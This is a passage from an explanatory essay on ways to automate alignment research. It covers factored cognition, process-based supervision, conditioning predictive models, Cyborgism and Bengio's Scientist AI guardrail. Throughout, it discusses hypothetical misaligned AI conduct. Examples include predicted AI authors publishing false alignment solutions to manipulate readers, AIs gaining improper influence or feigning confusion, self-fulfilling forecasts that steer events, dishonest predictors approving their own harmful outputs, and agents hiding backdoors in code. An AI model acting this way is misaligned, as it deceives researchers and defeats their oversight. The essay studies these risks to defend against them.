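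Almost every task on the list suits a question-answering system, where a researcher supplies text and gets text back. This is partly because Ought asked for pairs of inputs and ideal outputs, and nobody can write down in advance the ideal output of a month of experiments. A model could do every task on the list well and still leave a person to notice when an experiment's results look strange.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work can't be automated. The announcement gives the example of research that is 70% easy to automate and 30% impossible. If those are shares of a researcher's time, then by Amdahl's law even instant automation of the easy part makes the research only about 3.3 times faster. That speedup would be very welcome, but the research would not keep up with AI development that had no such bottleneck.

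A commenter proposed having a model scan past writing on alignment for shaky inferences and hidden assumptions. The commenter said that most of the output might be garbage, but that one real discovery could change the field. Someone would have to read through thousands of false alarms to find that discovery, and would need research taste to recognise it.

### Wentworth's objection to dividing problems

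In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked factored cognition in what he called a one-sided rant. He thought anybody who had worked at a technology company would know how badly people divide up cognitive problems. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows how to write one. An owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a better contract than the two of them together. The same goes for a product designer who can program. Companies would gain a lot from solving this problem and have long tried to.

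Wentworth did not deny that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But an alignment strategy based on factored cognition has to divide every problem, and then divide the pieces, so a single piece that doesn't divide well may be enough to make it fail. A commenter gave an example from engineering, where a fault that seems to lie in a laser is sometimes easiest to fix by changing an algorithm. If one person works on the laser and another on the algorithm, the team may never find that fix.

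He also expected bad answers to spread through a large tree of workers. A worker near the bottom ignores its question and returns an urgent, persuasive message for whoever is at the top. The workers above pass on whatever they find convincing. With enough workers, the most persuasive messages will be the ones that reach the top, even if everybody is honest and doing their best.

Other researchers replied that copies of one model have less reason to compete with each other than employees do, and that designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a company must train each new employee. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought supporters should then make these methods central to their proposals and test them on people. He was not persuaded by the argument that a tree of AI workers could be vastly larger than any company, since companies seem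 to get worse at cooperating as they grow.

The relay was also inconclusive. Wentworth had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and that problems got solved when one person ignored them and did everything in a single turn. One of Wentworth's critics replied that he had predicted the poor result beforehand, because ten minutes is too short to explain a hard problem, and that he would have been much more hopeful about thirty.

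Wentworth's objection is strongest against versions of factored cognition in which each worker sees very little. A laboratory can weaken the objection by giving every worker the full record of the project, but it then loses some of the safety of small tasks, and each worker starts to look more like the colleague that factored cognition was supposed to replace. Experiments also weaken the objection. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about a group of workers who could test their answers, since workers are less likely to accept a persuasive message after its prediction fails. This favours using decomposition for empirical research over conceptual research, although people most need help checking conceptual research.

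### Byrnes on learning without outcomes

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that even if research can be divided, a system might have to learn from successes and failures to become any good at it. He criticizes a version of process-based supervision that he learned from Karnofsky. Unlike Ought's, it doesn't require anybody to understand how the AI thinks. The AI works in a sealed environment, perhaps for hours, and then proposes a step, such as sending an email or running a command. Reviewers judge a small fraction of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Each verdict trains only the thinking that led to that step.

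The rest of the time, a scaffold can carry out the proposals automatically, but training never rewards the AI for the results. Byrnes agrees that this solves a real problem. If an AI gained improper influence over people and this helped a project succeed, ordinary training would reinforce the behaviour without anyone noticing, while this method would not. But he doubts that it would stop an AI from developing long-term goals of its own.

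His main complaint is that the AI would lose ability. He imagines an employee who believes the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge the email on how sensible it looks. Such an employee has no interest in whether the project succeeds. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel for its bolts. This may be exactly the right question, but to pick it out from a thousand similar ones, the reviewer would need to know almost as much about the design as the AI does, and might have to redo much of the project to learn it.

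The problem is worse with experiments, because good researchers choose them to resolve their own confusion. A reviewer can't see what the AI is confused about, and can only reward proposals that seem likely to resolve the sort of confusion an AI might have. The AI may then learn to claim confusion it doesn't have. This kind of training also discourages moves that look wrong to experts but turn out to be brilliant, such as a famous one that AlphaGo played. Byrnes suspects that an AI trained this way could not achieve anything significant.

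One reply is that judging a step is easier than inventing it, so a system trained to produce the steps a reviewer likes best can become better at producing them than the reviewer, just as a novelist can write better novels than any of the critics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provides some evidence for this in mathematics, reporting that feedback on each step of a solution led to better performance than feedback on the final answer alone. But whether a line of algebra is right doesn't depend on the rest of the project, whereas the answer to the question about the bolts does.

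Another reply is that "learning from outcomes" can mean two things. A process-trained system still reads the results of its experiments and can change its plans in response. It just isn't rewarded when a project succeeds. Reviewers can partly make up for this by studying how earlier projects turned out and judging later proposals accordingly. The lessons then reach the AI through people, which is slow, and the AI's research taste may never get far beyond theirs. These drawbacks might be acceptable in alignment research, since many of the outcomes that matter would arrive too late to learn from anyway.

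Byrnes also says that his conclusions may not carry over to language models, since he has in mind a future AI that learns mostly by trial and error. Language models learn a great deal from human writing, which records the results of centuries of research. Byrnes finds it plausible that an AI trained almost entirely to imitate such text would be fairly safe, but he is highly sceptical that it could be powerful enough to transform the world.

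## Asking a predictive model to write the research

A model trained to predict human writing might produce research that no human has written yet. Byrnes doubted that imitation could be that powerful. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful and propose giving the model a context in which good alignment research is the likely continuation. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier analysis of the strategy, credits it to the pseudonymous researcher janus.

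### How a prompt works as evidence

The proposal starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that gathered this text to a camera pointed at the world. Predicting what the camera will show requires some model of the people and events in front of it.

A prompt is then evidence about which world the text comes from. If *w* stands for a possible state of the world, an ideal predictor calculates

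P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(*w* | prompt) × P(continuation | *w*, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. Suppose the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, followed by the title page of a report dated a year later. To continue it well, the model has to fill in a year of work. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a plausible description of language models, but they don't claim to have established it.

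One test of this idea used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what an article with that title would say. When the document was also labelled a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution and listed what the report would cover. The label changed the kind of document, but neither version contained any new research. The test was imperfect because GPT-3.5's training went beyond prediction.

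An accurate prediction of what somebody would write can still be false. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to address this problem by separating what people said from what is true. The problem matters a great deal for experiments. In the sycophancy project, a base model could write a convincing paper with a table of agreement rates even though nobody had run the experiments.

Hubinger and colleagues prefer a predictor to an agent mainly because they think training is less likely to give it hidden goals. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal to learn, so training might more easily find a system that has some simple goal of its own and behaves well for strategic reasons. Predicting text is about as simple as a goal can be, so a deceptive system loses its advantage in simplicity. They also argue that a predictor can supply long-term plans, since people make such plans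 and the model can predict people.

### Choosing what to ask for

A model prompted to continue a post dated 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, may predict what somebody today would write while pretending to be in 2050, because it has seen only past text. In informal tests, a version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had classified the same excerpts as authentic with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and the model sometimes classified an article as inauthentic when dated 2050 but authentic when dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text labelled with its true date and web address, so that a researcher could later supply a future date in the same format.

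A more modest request is to predict the work of a known researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers are much more productive on their best days than on their worst, so predicting a long run of best days could help with brainstorming, designing experiments and criticising arguments. This is far less demanding than asking the model for a complete solution, and safer.

### When a misaligned AI is the likeliest author

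An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Asking a predictive model for exceptionally good alignment research could likewise lead it to predict what an AI would write, possibly an AI with goals its developers never intended. Such an AI might publish a false solution to manipulate whoever relied on it.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10% of the futures consistent with a prompt contain misaligned AI authors, who would write the requested paper with probability 0.5. Human authors in the other futures would write it with probability 0.01. By Bayes' theorem, the share of such papers that come from the AI authors is

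(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 85%.

If misaligned AI authors exist in only 1% of the futures, they still write about a third of the papers. Asking for an ordinary paper lowers their share more. If human authors would write such a paper with probability 0.2, and the other original numbers stay the same, the AI authors' share falls to about 22%.

This can happen even if the predictor has no bad intentions and isn't superintelligent. A human trying their best to imitate a manipulative AI would also be a poor source of advice. The method also doesn't help much in the situations where people most need it, because predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist there.

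Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that make powerful AI less likely in the world the model predicts, for example by describing a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. They also consider describing a nuclear war after which some alignment researchers survive and keep working. The war would be hypothetical, since the aim is only to read the model's prediction of what the survivors would write.

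Such prompts are of limited help because the events they describe are improbable. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and could fake any evidence. If the events in the prompt have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the model should assign odds of about 10 to 1 that they are fake.

This limit also rules out most forms of factored cognition. If a researcher feeds a predicted year of research back into the model as though it had appeared overnight, the next prompt is even less plausible. Separate requests avoid that problem, but each one might return the work of a misaligned author. If the chance of that is an independent 1% per request, the chance of it happening at least once in a hundred requests is 63%.

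Hubinger and colleagues conclude that no prompt makes the method safe at every level of ability. They hope it could safely produce what a group of very capable people could achieve in perhaps five years under perfect conditions, and that this would be enough to help align the next generation of models.

The argument about authors is sound for an ideal predictor, but there is little evidence that real models draw such inferences about who wrote a text. In one sample, GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". The model may have inferred that the author was an AI, or OpenAI's additional training may have taught it to describe itself that way.

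### Predictions that affect what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in a share price, they may sell and cause the fall. Let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability of a fall after the model announces the probability *p*. A forecast *p* is correct after people act on it if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and more than one value of *p* may satisfy this. If *f*(0.5) = 0.5 and *f*(0.98) = 0.98, both forecasts are correct, but the second has a better expected accuracy score because the outcome is more certain. A model that selected forecasts to improve its score would steer events towards more predictable outcomes.

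Training on old text doesn't settle whether a model will favor self-fulfilling predictions, because its predictions could not affect text that already existed. A predicted paper with the conclusion that one alignment approach will succeed could draw money and people to that approach. The prediction might then look accurate even if a neglected approach was better.

One remedy is to use a random number generator to pick rare occasions when nobody will read the model's output. Researchers then ask the model to predict what happens on those occasions, when its output cannot influence anyone. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because other AI systems might guess the unread prediction and act on it. They think the predicted world would probably have to contain no powerful AI, an even stricter condition than avoiding misaligned authors.

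### Keeping the direction with a person

Nicholas Kees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, also want to use a base model, but with a person involved throughout the writing. The person supplies the goals and direction, and the model supplies variety. Kees and janus object to question-answering systems as well as agents. A system that reliably answers hard questions has to stay on task, reason in several steps and keep track of reality, so building one develops many of the abilities a dangerous agent would need.

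A base model lacks these abilities and wanders off the subject, but Kees and janus regard this as useful. It can continue almost any line of thought and start afresh from any point, and its best outputs can be very good even if most are poor. Their main tool, Loom, displays text as a tree. The user generates several continuations, follows one, and returns to an earlier branch if that one leads nowhere. janus typically chose again within a paragraph, after generating anywhere from a handful of continuations to about a hundred. Choosing one of eight continuations gives the text up to three bits of direction (log₂ 8 = 3). These choices add up over a long document, so janus could steer the text precisely while writing very little of it.

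janus used GPT-3 to explore new concepts, draft posts and criticise ideas through imagined conversations with researchers, but reports that it was not "massively directly helpful" for alignment research because the model was too weak. janus benefited more indirectly, by learning through hours of close use how language models behave. One lesson, which janus wrote about in 2020, was that asking a model for intermediate reasoning steps improves its answers. This is a reason for alignment researchers to spend time with base models, but weak evidence that a base model can do their research.

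A commenter on the essay also doubted that only the person steers, because the model has already shaped the options the person chooses from. A laboratory might also be tempted to automate the person's part by recording which branches good researchers select and training a model to make the same choices. Kees and janus warn that this would turn the arrangement into an agent.

### What people still have to do

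Applied to the eight stages of a project, the two methods leave people with the following work.

| Stage | Predicting a finished paper | Cyborgism |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Describe the topic and a plausible author | Choose among many framings, or write another |
| Reading the literature | Check that the cited papers exist and support the claims | Do the same while the text develops |
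| Proposing a hypothesis | Judge the hypothesis in the predicted paper | Select and combine ideas from several branches |
| Designing an experiment | Extract the design and look for flaws | Build the design a paragraph at a time |
| Writing code | Test and repair the predicted code | Choose among versions, then test and repair |
| Running it | Do all of it, since the predicted results are not data | Do all of it |
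| Interpreting results | Put the real data in a new prompt and judge the analysis | Explore rival explanations and decide between them |
| Deciding what to do next | Decide, then write the next prompt | Decide, after exploring several options |

Predicting a finished paper saves more time, but the person sees the argument only when it is complete and may not know what sort of author the model predicted. In Cyborgism, the person can reject a bad continuation as soon as it appears, but has to read many branches that are then discarded. Another commenter argued from Amdahl's law that this approach would be too slow, and would be very surprised if it made research even 50% faster. A maximum speedup of 50% would mean that the person's part takes two thirds of the original working time. That seems plausible for someone who reads five versions of every paragraph, though a single unexpected idea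 could still be worth the effort.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Both proposals are harder to apply to the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Companies train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Hubinger and colleagues considered whether a model trained on human ratings in this way might still be a predictor with a condition built in. Their best argument for this uses a result by Korbak and colleagues about training that penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. If *p*₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of producing text *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

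*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*).

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reward as evidence. Training of this kind can make a rare text common, but it can't produce a text that the base model gave zero probability. Real training only approximates the formula. For example, trained models often settle into a narrow range of answers, which the formula does not predict.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that such training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al., 2026) suggests that this depends on the task. Several surprising findings about reinforcement learning held only when the pretrained model could already do the task well given several attempts. On harder tasks, the unusual methods behind those findings achieved little, but standard reinforcement learning still worked, so it seems to do more than bring out what a model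 can already do easily. The study measured performance, so it doesn't show whether the training also produced goals.

Even if a modern assistant is still a predictor, its training usually teaches it to speak as a helpful AI. Hubinger and colleagues advised against conditioning a model this way, because it then predicts what an AI would write. If the assistant is no longer a predictor, none of their methods for choosing a safe prompt apply. An agent could read a prompt about researchers who survived a nuclear war, write in their style, and still pursue its own goal.

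People can continue to practise cyborgism with base models, since companies publish some of them. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023) reports that participants in two research training programmes took it up in 2023. Kees and Sofia Vanhanen later presented another interface, Pantheon. A person can also branch and select a trained assistant's outputs, but the branches will tend to be more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

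Access to strong models is a growing problem for both proposals. *The case for predictive models* argues that predictors can compete because, "for the moment at least", they are the most advanced systems available. That was a reasonable description of base models when language models got most of their ability from predicting text. A laboratory that uses only base models in 2026 gives up whatever reinforcement learning has added since, including much of the skill at long technical tasks that makes newer models useful for research.

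## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that estimates what is true, whereas a base model predicts what somebody would write. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that divided agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

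The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories that could explain the available observations, each with a probability. An inference machine takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over those theories. In the sycophancy project, the world model might give a probability of 0.6 to the theory that the chatbot seeks approval and 0.4 to the theory that it treats the user's statement as evidence. A researcher asks whether the chatbot will agree with a false belief less often when the belief is a third person's rather than the user's. If the probability of a drop is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the inference machine returns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

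Averaging is also a precaution. If one plausible theory predicts that an action will do serious harm, the average reflects that risk, whereas a system that relied only on the theory it rated most probable might miss it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed this sketch into a specification with a formal safety argument. In this version, a Predictor supplies every probability and an Explainer suggests what the Predictor should consider. The system rewrites its sources, learns to predict from the rewritten text, and checks each prediction for safety before releasing it.

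### Separating claims from facts

The first stage turns every source into statements that are either true or false. Most become records that somebody said something, with the author, place and date attached. For example, a page by the Flat Earth Society becomes the statement that the society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. That statement is true because the society did claim it. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to work out its probability. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs that have been run enter the data as facts.

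A base model learns to continue the Flat Earth page by arguing that the Earth is flat. It may also learn to write like a person who fears death, and so pick up something like that fear. The Predictor would instead have to explain why people wrote these texts. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from adopting the goals of the people it reads about.

The distinction would also help with research results. In the sycophancy project, the recorded fact would be that the scoring code returned 30% agreement. The chatbot's actual rate of agreement would remain uncertain, because a bug in the code could have produced the figure.

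Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because a program that could reliably tell measurements from claims would need some of the judgement that the Predictor is supposed to learn. Their safeguard is to treat a source as a claim by default, which avoids recording false statements as facts but leaves the Predictor fewer true facts to learn from.

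### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor receives a context *x* and a statement *y*, and estimates

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *D*ₙ is a fixed collection of *n* rewritten records, and *P*₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data and favours short causal explanations. *P*ₙ is the Bayesian posterior, or what an ideal reasoner with this prior would believe after seeing the records. Nobody can compute it exactly for so many statements, so training only pushes the Predictor towards it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on the effects those answers will have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

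A neural network's immediate answer to a hard question may contradict its other answers. The Explainer therefore proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and how likely the answer is given them, then averages over several sets of statements. When a record says that somebody claimed *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among its proposed statements. Training can then adjust the probability the Predictor assigns to *x* even if no record states *x* as a fact.

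The direct answer and the average should agree. In the earlier example, training would penalise the inconsistency if a Predictor gave 0.62 by averaging over the two theories but 0.8 when asked directly.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether current language models already have this consistency without special training. Each item gave a model records, such as how often a news source had been right. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. Across 90 items, the models' direct answers differed from the averages implied by their other answers by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the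 questions.

In all seven models, more inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate. This could be useful in research, because a person can measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the true probabilities as from its own averages, although many items gave only verbal descriptions, which made the exact probabilities hard to infer. A deceptive model could also be consistent. Potash did not test Scientist AI itself, so the results don't show whether Scientist AI's training would work.

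### Training without a stake in the outcome

Rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers may teach it to influence people. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training. The training score, the network's updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen.

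Suppose the Predictor forecasts that an alignment method will succeed, funders put money into it, and it does succeed. The laboratory must not reward the Predictor for this, but it can add the success to the data for a later training run, treated like any other record. This rule would be hard for a company to follow. Companies usually keep the versions that customers like and change the ones that embarrass them, and each such choice selects a model for its effects on people.

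The Predictor must still learn to estimate what would happen if a particular answer were released, because the safety check depends on these estimates. Training can penalise it for estimating the consequences badly, but not for causing them.

The formal definition of consequence invariance uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle swaps possible futures that are equally likely under the prior and leaves the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart in the same way.

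Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a position on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecast. If left and right are mirror images under the prior, an invariant Predictor that pushes the position right from −5 must push it left just as strongly from +5. It therefore can't steer the position towards +10 from both sides, but it could steer it towards 0, because reflection leaves 0 unchanged.

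Ordinary errors can break this symmetry, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every Predictor produced during training. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They leave to future work exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule about rewards.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment because several forecasts may each be correct once announced. The Predictor can estimate the effect of announcing each one, but something has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this choice as a problem for the scaffold. The system as a whole still influences the future, but Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to follow written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

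### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The Predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to answers that multiply a small risk. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

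The same check can apply to another AI system's actions. A laboratory could have an agent propose an experiment and let the guardrail block it if the predicted risk were too high.

But small risks can add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the system releases a hundred answers, each just below it. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by nearly 5, which turns a 0.1% chance of harm into about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on single answers does not limit the risk of a whole deployment. They suggest a total risk budget but leave its design to later work. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

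### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The guardrail relies on the Predictor, so a dishonest Predictor could approve its own harmful answers. The safety argument is about how likely training is to produce such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit the designers set, compared with a Predictor that never answers. The probabilities in this comparison come from the ideal posterior *P*ₙ, so the definition leaves out dangers that the data don't reveal.

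The argument has three steps:

1. The harms in question require many coordinated errors. One wrong forecast will not put a system beyond human control, but a long series of false assurances might.
2. Very few Predictors make errors in the right pattern. Even among Predictors that score equally well in training, most make errors that have nothing to do with *H*.
3. Training does not search for those few, because it gives no reward for bringing about *H* or anything else.

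In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. For this harm to occur, the Predictor must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

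Independence would be a very poor assumption here, because a change to one part of a network can affect its answers to millions of questions, and networks often get similar questions wrong together. A Predictor that had learned to classify gradual flattery as harmless might approve most of the 10,000 turns for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely without much effect on its training score.

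The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training scores. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network is random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the upper bound on that probability is 1, so the theorem gives no protection.

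The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that *C* exists. The conclusion is useful only under further assumptions:

- *C* and *R* are both small enough for the specified harm.
- Training gives enough weight to questions about safety that errors on them affect the score.
- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Otherwise even a perfectly accurate Predictor would be dangerous.
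- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that honest predictions lead to harm.

No one can directly compute *C* or *R*. Researchers could search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that *R* is small there, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers would also learn little about the bands a finished Predictor would occupy by randomly sampling untrained networks, because these almost never predict well.

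A simpler result doesn't need *C* and *R*. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the system becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Because this result describes a limit, a laboratory can't use it to determine whether its current Predictor is close enough.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which is stronger than the proof supports. In the argument, accuracy and safety support each other because deception requires inaccurate answers, but nobody has shown that *R* is small for any particular harm.

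### Objections to accuracy

Most human writing consists of claims, so the Predictor's training data would contain few plain facts outside mathematics and the experimental sciences. The Predictor might learn to treat "*x* is true" as meaning "people would say *x*", which would defeat the purpose of rewriting the sources.

Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually explain claims better than other claims do. If fifty laboratories report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation is often that it does. If it doesn't, each report needs a separate explanation. A belief about the compound must also account for measurements, translations and anything that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues treat the idea that facts explain claims better as an assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim as a fact and then as something people say, and comparing the answers.

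The reply is convincing for the compound but less so for conceptual alignment research. A small group of researchers who read each other's work can share a mistake, and there may be no measurement that exposes it. An honest Predictor should then report uncertainty. That would be more useful than false confidence, but the researchers would still have to resolve the question themselves.

Another objection is that some contested claims, such as moral ones, may be neither true nor false. The system can still record that somebody made the claim, which is true whatever one thinks about morality. Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the system will find the moral truth. Their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite answer, and it assumes unlimited data and computation. For a real system, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high.

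### Objections to safety

A network might develop goals even if nobody rewards it for having them. To predict well, it may need to plan which calculations to make, and the part that does this planning could come to pursue some outcome in the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a part could do harm only by producing a coordinated pattern of errors, and that the bound covers this pattern whatever its cause.

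The disagreement is then about the size of *C*. Training doesn't directly reward dangerous goals, but it does reward ability, so it will indirectly favour dangerous Predictors if planning makes Predictors both more accurate and more likely to have harmful goals. Bengio and colleagues expect any such link to be weak and accidental. They suggest choosing a harmless trait as a stand-in for danger and checking whether information available during training, such as the size of the updates, can identify Predictors with that trait. A strong link between that information and the trait would be a warning that *C* is large.

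The Predictor's network might also contain information that its answers don't reflect. For instance, it could detect sabotage in an agent's code but assign a low probability to the statement that the code contains sabotage. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it must put its reasoning into statements that people can read, and the Predictor must assign those statements consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may contain beliefs that it cannot express in words. They argue that hidden beliefs would become dangerous only by distorting many safety answers. This argument again depends on the bound.

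The argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, several Predictors that interact, attacks through misleading questions, agents that use the Predictor as a component, or harm from honest mistakes. The last exclusion matters a great deal for alignment research because a Predictor with no hidden aims could still give a flawed alignment method a 90% chance of working if the evidence against it did not exist yet.

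### What LawZero has built

LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms.

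The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It cites a 2022 program by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. That program inferred the structure of Bayesian networks, which is a far narrower task than judging arbitrary statements in ordinary language. When LawZero announced the work in July 2026, it proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions but reported no results.

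Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff at that point and had not settled on a product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, said the organisation might eventually produce an entirely new model. In September, Canada and Germany backed LawZero with C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* links the funding to plans for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada.

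As of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt. None of these accounts describes a trained Scientist AI. LawZero may have had unpublished prototypes, but it had not given outsiders a capable system to test.

The first products may also differ from the system the safety argument describes. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although they think experiments with one could provide useful evidence. A model already trained to imitate people may start with some of their drives. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks would not apply to it, so a guardrail built from such a model would need separate evidence that it is honest.

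Scientist AI would also need to be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, a requirement Bengio set for any guardrail at the launch, according to TRT World. LawZero also expects it to suggest hypotheses to researchers, including AI safety researchers. But its first planned use is as a guardrail, and a laboratory that used it to supervise research agents would still depend on those agents to do the research.

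## Choosing experiments without an agent

A predictor could do more than supervise research agents if it could choose the experiments itself. A common view is that choosing experiments requires an agent. The University of Virginia's course module *AI Agents* teaches that a single call to a language model cannot do science, because each result determines what to do next.

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues agree that research is a loop but argue that it doesn't need an agent to run it. The predictor proposes experiments that are likely to distinguish between its competing theories. People run or simulate the experiments that pass the guardrail and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

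Bengio and colleagues want to use this cycle to investigate whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is reliably safe, and if so, how. They argue that an untrusted agent would be a poor assistant for this work because it might propose code with back doors that people couldn't detect.

### Expected information gain

The system needs a way to compare experiments before anyone runs them. A standard measure is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to Lindley's work in 1956. It is the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

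H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a hypothesis known to be true has an entropy of 0. If *θ* stands for the true hypothesis and *y* for the result of experiment *x*, then

EIG(*x*) = H(*p*(*θ*)) − Σ P(*y* | *x*) × H(*p*(*θ* | *x*, *y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible results.

Suppose the chatbot in the sycophancy project is equally likely to be seeking approval or treating the user's statement as evidence. Experiment A retrains a small chatbot without human ratings, and its result is positive if the new version agrees with false beliefs less often. Experiment B puts a few dozen new questions to the existing chatbot. A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the chatbot seeks approval and 0.1 if it doesn't. For B, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. All these numbers are invented.

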